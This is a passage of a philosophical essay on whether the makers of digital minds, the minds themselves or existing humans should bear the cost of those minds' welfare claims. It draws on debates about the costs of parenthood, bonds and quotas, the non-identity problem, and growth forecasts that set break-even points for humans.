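Another answer to the creator-pays view is that children benefit everyone. They grow up to pay taxes, work in hospitals and fund the pensions of people who never had children. Some writers therefore call children *public goods*, which are goods, such as clean air, that non-payers can't be kept from enjoying. They also appeal to the *principle of fair play*, the idea that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share of it.

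Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, describes environmentalists who regularly clear litter from a beach. More people come to enjoy the beach, and it fills with litter again. The environmentalists can fairly ask the visitors to help with the next clean-up. But Robert Nozick argued that the principle behind this request lets people force benefits on others and then demand payment. In his example, neighbours take turns running a radio programme, and it is doubtful that someone who never wanted it owes them a day of broadcasting.

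Olsaretti concedes that some of the main benefits of children are not public goods in the strict sense, since a state could refuse to pay pensions to people without children. She calls them *socialized goods*, because welfare states deliberately pass on the results of parents' work to everyone. She argues that fairness requires non-parents to contribute to the costs because the state gives them these benefits.

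*Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* objects that today's children will also draw on the welfare system, so parents don't necessarily bring it a net benefit. Casal and Williams also object that fairness requires other people to contribute only when parents take on the costs in order to benefit those people, and most people have children for other reasons.

The fair-play argument gives even less support to the makers of digital minds. A customer who buys a digital accountant's services from a company has already paid for the benefit and doesn't also owe the company a contribution to the accountant's upkeep. The argument applies better if the state taxes what the minds earn and spends the money on everyone. Even then, fairness would hardly require humans to give back more than they had gained. In the variant with gains, each human could give back five points, which would raise the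 minds from 60 to about 64. Fair play can't justify making humans give up another 20 points each to bring the minds to 80.

### Could the minds pay for themselves?

Tomlin thinks the debate has overlooked the children themselves, who benefit most from their upbringing. He suggests that once they grow up, they should help fund the next generation rather than repay their own parents. This could be one of several sources of money, and he expects the best scheme to include contributions from parents too.

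Normally, nobody may charge people for a benefit they didn't ask for. Tomlin allows it if the benefit is necessary for an acceptable life, the recipient can't consent, and it would be unreasonable to wait until she can. Magnusson illustrates this with a pilot who flies to rescue hikers trapped by an avalanche. The pilot can't contact the hikers and they will soon freeze, so it seems fair to charge them part of the cost afterwards.

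Magnusson accepts this verdict about the hikers but not about children. The pilot didn't cause the avalanche, whereas parents choose to put a child in need, partly because they want the experience of meeting its needs. If the pilot had stranded the hikers because she enjoyed rescuing people, she couldn't reasonably charge them for the rescue.

This objection is at least as strong against a company that creates needy minds for profit. Tomlin's conditions also don't fit the running example. A mind at 60 already has an acceptable life without the extra 20 points. If it is an adult from the moment it starts running, the company can ask whether it wants to borrow money for a better life.

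Charging minds for their own creation could also trap them in debt from their first day, which would give their owners an excuse to keep them working. Bostrom and Shulman propose that no AI capable of informed consent should have to work without it. But engineered consent is a poor safeguard, and they add that an unusually compliant AI could copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

### Keeping a society going

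Hodgson (2025), in *Parental justice*, disputes the debate's starting assumption that parents should bear the costs of a child by default because they chose to have it. Hodgson separates responsibility for an act from responsibility for a cost. If a father falls into a coma and a neighbour pays for a taxi to take his child to school, the father is not to blame for failing to drive, but he should still pay the fare. Equally, someone can make a free choice without being responsible for all the costs that follow from it.

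Hodgson therefore asks how a just society would define the position of a parent. Every society needs new members to do its work and run its institutions, so having children serves a *public purpose*. Too few children would weaken those institutions, and too many would overwhelm them. Between these limits, citizens could vote on how fast the population should grow and make having children cheaper or more expensive to reach that rate. Leaving the decision to individuals would give someone with eight children far more influence over the size of the population than someone with none.

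On this approach, who should pay for the 900 minds depends on how a just society would define the position of a maker of digital minds. The company's free choice to create them doesn't settle the question. If society doesn't need the minds, the 99 humans who would each lose 20 points have a strong objection to rules that let the company pass the cost on to them. These humans could vote to welcome some minds and charge the maker for the rest.

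Climate ethics offers another test of whether creators should be held responsible for what their offspring use. Olsaretti and Trifan, in *My Child, Whose Emissions?* (2025), compare a couple who live frugally and have one child with a childless couple who drive everywhere and fly often. By one estimate, having a child in the United States adds 9,441 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions, if people keep emitting at current rates. Some philosophers conclude that having the child is as wrong as the extravagant lifestyle, and for the same reason.

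Olsaretti and Trifan argue that the reasons differ. The extravagant couple exceed their fair carbon budget, but the parents may stay within theirs, at least if they have only a certain number of children, because a child's emissions don't all count against its parents' budget. Having the child may still be wrong when others are failing to do their part and the parents ought to make up for it, since people can be answerable for emissions they cause even when those emissions don't count against their own budget.

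Under this distinction, the company hasn't necessarily taken more than its due, because the electricity that a digital mind uses may come out of the mind's own fair share. But the company is still responsible for making everyone else's share smaller. Olsaretti and Trifan also recognize that affluent societies need some children to replace people who die. This gives parents a justification that someone who makes 900 minds at once probably lacks.

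### Which differences hold up

Commercial motive is the most obvious difference between a company and a parent, but the other humans lose 20 points each whether the creator wanted profit or companionship. Parents, too, have children partly for their own benefit. The motive matters more for the minds, since Bostrom and Shulman warn that profit-oriented firms and states may lack the instincts that lead most parents to care for their children. A profit motive also makes it easier to charge the creator, who can pass the cost on to customers or drop the project.

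A better reason for treating the cases differently is that a company has no right to procreate. Olsaretti assumes that people have a moral right to decide whether to have children, limited by duties to the child and the rights of others. This right could explain why neighbours must accept some costs. A company has no similar interest in becoming a parent. A couple who wanted to raise one digital child might have such an interest, and so might a digital mind that wanted a child of its own, but that interest would not give either of them a right to create 900.

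Whether a society needs digital minds to replace its members depends on its circumstances. The 100 humans in the running case can live at level 100 without anyone else. But a country with very few births might want digital minds to keep its hospitals and courts open. Hodgson argues that even if robots did most of the work, people would still need other humans for emotional support, and as judges and political representatives. A robot with no inner life may be a poor substitute in those roles, but a digital mind with feelings and judgement might not be. If digital minds could fill these roles, creating some of them would serve the same public purpose as having children.

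The speed and number of arrivals make the clearest difference, because institutions that can absorb a slow rise in births may collapse if the population increases tenfold in a week. The risk is the same whether the newcomers are human or digital. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a biochemical reactor that could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how fast people could use it, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system.

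The reactor example also answers the objection that the reply would make it wrong to have children. The reply implies that having a child can impose a loss on others, if the child takes more from them than it gives them. But imposing this loss isn't usually wrong, because parents usually have a right to a family and help to keep society going, and the loss from one more child is small and spread among many people. Most people would accept limits on human births that lack these features, as in the reactor example.

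### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to regulate the reactor. One would require parents, before having offspring, to post a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs. The other is a quota, under which the state would issue a fixed number of permits. They think similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce very quickly, if people would accept such rules for humans with the same ability.

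A bond puts the creator-pays view into practice while protecting the minds if the creator goes bankrupt. It lets anyone create as many minds as they can fund. A quota limits the total loss even when nobody can predict what the minds will need, but it leaves open who should pay for the minds it allows. A government could combine the two by requiring a bond for each mind created within the quota.

Money can't solve every problem that new claimants bring. If people could duplicate themselves, whoever could afford the most copies might win an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share her vote with them. This would protect other voters' influence, but each copy would have less say than an ordinary citizen.

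### An endowment for 900 minds

We can use the running case to work out how large a bond would have to be. Suppose the creator must provide an *endowment*, a stock of resources set aside for the minds, that raises the welfare of all 900 from 60 to 80 without any loss to other humans. Assume that one unit of resources gives a human one point of welfare and a digital mind nine, as in the original transfer, and that these rates stay the same however much anyone has.

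The minds need 900 × 20 = 18,000 points, so the endowment must contain 18,000 ÷ 9 = 2,000 units, or about 2.2 units per mind. The total equals what the 100 humans would have given up at 20 points each.

For most creators, this would be far too much. It is 40 times the 50 units the company owner in the earlier example gained by creating the minds. She would create them only if each brought her more than 2.2 units, so the rule would prevent any creation that was profitable only because other people would pay for the minds' fair share.

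Even 2,000 units may not be enough, because the minds would be at 80 and the humans still at 100. If the duty to transfer is a duty to equalize, the humans would each have to give up 10 points to bring everyone to 90. To prevent that claim, the creator would have to raise the minds to 100, which would take 4,000 units. An endowment of 2,000 units is enough only if justice requires no more than 80 for the minds.

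If the duty is to put resources where they produce the most welfare, no endowment for digital minds is enough, because they would still have a better claim than existing humans to every additional unit of resources.

The company must also provide real resources, because if it only deposits money and the supply of electricity is fixed, the minds will use the money to outbid humans for electricity. Olsaretti and Trifan assume that parents can't offset their child's emissions by planting trees or funding wind power. A company might do better by building new power stations, but it couldn't make more land.

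Suppose the creator overcomes these problems and gives the minds everything they are due. Whether this restores mere addition depends on who pays. If her profits exactly cover the endowment, every human stays at 100, nobody wrongs the minds, and all three of Parfit's conditions hold. If she pays out of her own savings, the minds' existence leaves her worse off, so this isn't strictly a mere addition. But she chose this, and the other 99 humans have lost nothing.

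The first step of the two-step argument then harms no one except perhaps the creator. At the second step, no one owes the minds anything more, because they already have their share. So the argument can't show that existing humans may rightly end up much worse off.

### Claims that keep growing

An endowment large enough today may be too small later, for instance if the minds become able to benefit more from resources. But if the duty is to bring them to a fixed level, they will need fewer resources once they benefit more from each unit. If an upgrade doubled what each mind gets from a unit, 1,000 units would be enough to raise all 900 minds from 60 to 80.

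If what a mind is due depends on how good its life could be, however, an upgrade can increase its claim after its creator has paid. Suppose justice requires that each mind get four-fifths of the welfare in the best life it can have. The best possible level was 100 when the creator paid for 80, but an upgrade raises it to 1,000, so each mind is now due 800. Giving each of the 900 minds the extra 720 points would take 72,000 units, more than seven times the total welfare of the 100 humans under No creation. The natural extension of the creator-pays view is to treat such an upgrade like a new creation and require whoever makes it to fund the resulting claims.

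Reproduction is harder to insure against. Suppose the minds double in number every year, and each copy starts at level 60, like the originals. If they share the original endowment of 2,000 units equally, everyone is at 70 after one year and 65 after two. After ten years there are 921,600 minds, each hardly above 60. Equalizing welfare between minds and humans would then lower every human's welfare by almost 40 points. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such unchecked population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

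To prevent this, the rule could apply to minds as well as companies, so that any mind that copies itself must endow the copy. Suppose a mind gave its whole endowment to a single copy, much as the child in Olsaretti's example gives everything to the grandchild. The mind would fall back to 60 and the copy would rise to 80, but the other minds and the humans would lose nothing.

Holding a digital mind liable for its copies seems fair if it could choose whether to copy itself. If its maker designed it to want copies above all else, the maker should remain liable for them. Bostrom and Shulman likewise hold that an AI's original developer and whoever creates a particular copy both have a duty to consider the AI's welfare.

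Some minds may break the rule and make copies they can't support. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to make producing them less attractive. But a copy with less political power still needs just as much electricity, and if neither the copy nor its maker can provide it, humans and other minds will have to.

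## How large the loss would be and which humans it would reach

Humans who have to support digital minds may still end up better off than if nobody had created any, because the minds' work could make the world much richer. In Douglas's terms, the harm would then be compensated. Creating digital minds harms existing humans overall only if those humans lose more than they gain.

### The break-even point

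Let *k* be the world's annual output with digital minds divided by what it would have been at the same date without them, and let *s* be the share of output that humans keep. Without the minds, humans would have had all the output, so with them they have *s* × *k* times as much as they would have had. They lose if *s* × *k* is below 1. For example, humans who keep a quarter of the output gain only if the minds make it more than four times as large.

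Suppose everyone gets an equal share and there are *N* digital minds for each human. Humans then keep 1/(1 + *N*) of the wealth and break even when *k*, the factor by which wealth grows, is 1 + *N*. With nine digital minds for each human, as in the running case, the world would have to become more than ten times as rich for humans to gain.

Growth that would have happened without digital minds doesn't count toward *k*. If the world would have doubled its wealth by 2050 without them and triples it with them, *k* is 1.5. Growth that AI systems without interests could have produced doesn't count either. If a company could build equally productive systems that felt and wanted nothing, building digital minds instead would add claimants but no wealth. *k* would then be 1, and anything humans shared would be a net loss to them. Economists' growth estimates cover AI in general, so they are best read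 as upper limits on *k*.

### One part in ten thousand

Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, humans break even if wealth grows 10,000-fold. If it grows a millionfold, they end up 100 times richer than they would have been, but if it grows only 100-fold, they end up with a hundredth of what they would have had.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), humans produce energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each unit of output needed as much energy as it does now, a 10,000-fold increase in output would take all of that sunlight. Collecting the light that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would allow only a 100-fold increase. To grow 10,000-fold, the economy would therefore have to become far more energy-efficient or extend into space, where solar farms could capture over a billion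 times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun.

The compromise could leave humans well off in the long run but ruin them if it took effect too early. A safer version would guarantee humans at least what they would have had without digital minds, and let their share of total wealth fall only as that total rises.

### A basic income shared with copies

In Shulman and Bostrom's other example, a basic income paid to humans and digital minds alike, the loss to humans depends on how quickly the number of digital minds and the country's output each grow. Suppose a country of 1,000 humans spends a fixed fraction of its output on a basic income, which would give each human $20,000 a year. Then someone creates one digital mind. The number of digital minds grows 25-fold each year after that, and output doubles each year. Without the digital minds, output would have stayed the same.

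The 25-fold figure comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On recent trends, the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of copies to grow 25-fold each year.

| Years after the first mind | Digital minds | Equal payment to everyone | Payment to each human if payments follow the cost of living |
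|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 25 | $39,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 625 | $49,200 | $79,900 |
| 3 | 15,625 | $9,600 | $153,400 |
| 4 | 390,625 | $800 | $154,600 |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | $66 | $23,100 |
| 6 | 244,140,625 | $5 | $1,900 |

With equal payments, humans gain for two years and are worse off by the third. The last column shows what happens if a digital mind can live for a year on what a human needs for a day and the state pays everyone in proportion to need. Shulman and Bostrom use that ratio as an illustration. Humans do much better under these assumptions, but their loss is postponed by only three years. As long as the minds multiply faster than wealth grows, their low living costs can't protect humans indefinitely.

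The minds would probably not multiply this fast for long. The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every improvement to run more copies of equal ability, when they could instead run fewer, smarter systems. It is also an estimate of how many systems could run, whether or not they have interests. But even if the minds increased only threefold each year while output doubled, the equal payment would eventually fall below $20,000.

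### Which growth rates people defend

Estimates of how much AI will speed up growth differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts for the United States that 69 leading economists made between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was annual growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progressed so rapidly that by 2030 it could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance and were very unsure about growth under it, with 80% intervals for 2050 running from 1% to 7%.

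Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to accelerate for at least 75 years, but slowly. In their model, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links". Production requires many tasks that can't replace one another, so the slower tasks that humans still do limit output, however fast the machines become. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines have taken over.

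Other estimates of AI's effect on growth are lower still or far higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a range of scenarios. The lowest, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a boost of about 0.12% a year. The highest is growth of 30% a year, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks is possible by the end of the decade. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also suggests that growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20% to 30% a year.

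The highest estimates assume that machines can build more machines without human help. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. It finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. The first doubling would take longer, several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the tools for making them.

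The next table shows what these rates imply if the economy would otherwise have grown at 2% a year. Each rate is held constant from the start and all the extra growth is attributed to digital minds, which favors the case for creating them.

| Growth with digital minds | *k* after ten years | Most minds per human before equal sharing causes a loss | Years until *k* reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
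| 3.5% a year (economists' rapid scenario) | 1.16 | 0.16 | about 630 |
| 18% a year (a scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*) | 4.3 | 3.3 | 63 |
| 30% a year (Aschenbrenner) | 11 | 10 | 38 |
| Doubling every 20 months (Binder) | 52 | 51 | 23 |
| Doubling every year (Binder) | 840 | 839 | 14 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether some work will still need humans. Binder argues that even if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed. His assumptions fit digital minds that can do everything a human worker can. But a mind can have interests without being a good worker, so the existence of digital minds doesn't guarantee growth on this scale.

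### How many claimants, and what they do

There are about eight billion humans. If there were also 400 million digital minds, in line with Shiller's estimate for the early 2030s, equal sharing would leave humans worse off unless the minds raised the world's wealth by at least 5%. With eight billion minds, wealth would have to double. Shiller's two methods give totals from millions to tens of billions, and with 40 billion minds, wealth would have to reach six times its original level. The 2025 forecasters' median guess was far higher. If it is read as a trillion human-sized minds within ten years of the first, humans would break even only if the world became 126 times as rich.

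At Binder's fastest growth rate, humans could share equally with any of these populations after ten years and still gain. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, sharing equally with only about 1.5 billion minds would use up the 19% gain in 2060, and Shiller thinks more minds than that may exist by 2050. So if growth is modest, humans could lose even if the number of minds is modest too.

The size of the loss also depends on what the minds are for. In Shiller's median case, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Many of these would please their users without adding much to what the world produces, so they would raise *N* far more than *k*. In less likely scenarios with enormous populations, most of the minds are participants in simulations or replacements for office workers. Of these, only the workers would add much to the output that everyone shares.

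### What wealth leaves out

Wealth is an imperfect measure of how well humans live. A rich person who loses a tenth of her income usually loses much less than a tenth of her welfare, while a poor person may lose more. If humans were already rich enough, they could therefore fall slightly below the break-even point and hardly notice.

But greater output doesn't always reach people. The economy that grows fastest in Binder's calculation makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, not consumer goods. Humans might own a share of a vast industrial system that reinvests almost everything it makes. If machines make goods extremely cheaply, human services such as babysitting will also become expensive by comparison, and gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, will be a poor guide to what people can have. Binder therefore measures physical output. He estimates that giving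 everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times what is produced today.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that the pleasures of status and of power over others are "structurally scarce", since one person can have more only if someone else has less. A human with a small share of an immense fortune might have every material comfort but almost no influence. Binder similarly worries that governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers could ignore them, as rulers who live off oil wealth often do.

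Most humans could also lose even if humans gain on average. In the rapid scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's median respondent expected the richest 10% of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Suppose the other 90% would have held 30% of human wealth without digital minds and hold 20% with them. Humans as a whole break even when *s* × *k* is 1, but this majority breaks even only when it is 1.5. If *s* × *k* is between 1 and 1.5, humans gain on average but most of them lose.

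### Longer lives

Advanced AI could also lengthen people's lives, which measures of yearly income don't include. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judged AI that far surpasses humans solely by its effects on people alive today. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed with such AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI would kill everyone with probability *x*, it would still raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for a risk of up to 97%.

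His later models allow for safety research, for people's preference for the near future, and for the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. In many settings of these models, the best policy is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

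Bostrom deliberately leaves out digital minds with moral status, so he doesn't consider whether people would have to share with them. But his model includes the quality of each year of life, which sharing could lower. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe, and existing people would live another 1,400 years with the launch or 40 without it. They could give up about 97% of the quality of each year and still break even. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, they could give up no more than a third. Ten extra years would make up for a fall from 100 to 80, as in the running case, since 50 years at 80% of the quality are worth 40 full years.

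People who care less about the distant future would accept much less sharing. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, which is Bostrom's medium rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth only about 33. They would need to keep at least 56% of each year's quality for the longer life not to leave them worse off.

These calculations support creating digital minds only if humans need digital minds to live longer. If AI systems without interests could develop the same medicine, humans could live for 1,400 years without sharing resources with digital minds, so their longer lives would not compensate them for sharing.

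The gains would also differ from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The losses from sharing might fall on others. If the transfers began in thirty years and lifespans did not increase, most people who are now 80 would enjoy the early gains but die before the transfers started, while most of today's children would live to bear the losses.

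### Humans who are not yet born

All these people are alive when someone decides to create the minds. It is harder to say whether the decision can harm humans born much later. Who is born depends on which people meet and exactly when they conceive. Digital minds would change where people live and what work they do, so after a few generations almost no one born would have existed without the minds.

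Suppose that a woman born in 2130 has a welfare level of 80 because humans share their wealth with digital minds. If nobody had created digital minds, she would never have existed, and someone else would have had a level of 100. Since her life is good, the decision to create them hasn't made her worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

A strict person-affecting view, on which duties are owed only to existing people, limits the objection to creating digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such a view there is presumably no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries when the humans who would lose belong to a future generation whose membership depends on the choice. Those humans would not exist if the super-beneficiaries had not been created.

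Shulman and Bostrom think such a view is hard to accept because it implies, for example, that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. If limiting it would burden people alive today, there may even be a moral reason not to. Most people believe it would be wrong to leave later generations a damaged planet, and Parfit thought the same about using up natural resources. Anyone who agrees can't dismiss a loss to later humans just because creating digital minds makes no particular person worse off.

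It is hard to find a principle that protects later humans without also giving weight to the digital minds. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This explains what is bad about leaving later people a damaged planet. It also implies that 100 later humans at 80 would be worse than a different 100 at 100, but only if the 900 minds are left out of the count. If they are included, the two outcomes contain different numbers of people and the principle doesn't apply. Someone who applies it only to humans has to explain why the minds don't count, and broader principles that compare populations of different sizes may favour creating the minds.

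Shulman and Bostrom think the most plausible policy for people who are unsure about population ethics is to reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better. This would protect people alive now, but it wouldn't by itself protect someone born in 2130.

### Transfers a century later

Delay can therefore change what a person-affecting view implies, even if humans eventually give up just as much. Suppose someone creates the 900 minds now, human lives stay at 105 for a century, and a transfer then lowers them to 80. If everyone now alive has died by then, creating the minds has made every existing human better off. Presentists would approve of creating them, although they would forbid it if the transfer came immediately. Necessitarians would also approve, as long as everyone who would have been born either way had died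 before the transfer.

Existing humans can't rightly pass the loss to later humans by putting off the transfer. If the minds are at 60 and help could reach them, humans owe them the transfer now, and waiting a century would wrong them. The loss can rightly fall on later humans only if the duty itself arises later. That might happen because nobody knows how to improve the minds' lives until then, or because there are few minds at first. If there were one mind for every 1,000 humans and their number grew by 7% a year relative to the human population, hardly anyone would notice the loss from sharing at first. After a century, there would be almost nine minds for every ten humans.

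Some existing people would still regard the later transfer as a loss. As Bostrom notes, people may have preferences about future generations. A man who wants his family to prosper may care how his great-grandchildren live, whoever they turn out to be. But he can complain on his own behalf only if frustrating that wish makes his own life worse, which might happen after his death or not at all.

Longer lives would change the answer more. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about 93% of the people alive today would still be alive in a century, so most of them would have to take part in the transfer. Whether they lost overall would depend on why they lived so long. If the welfare levels measure the quality of each year, and people owe their longer lives to digital minds, they can expect about 97 years at 105 and 1,303 at 80 instead of 40 years at 100, which is far better. If they would have lived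 just as long without digital minds, the alternative is 1,400 years at 100, and creating digital minds reduces their expected lifetime welfare by about 18%. Because they were alive at the time of the decision, the non-identity problem doesn't remove their complaint.
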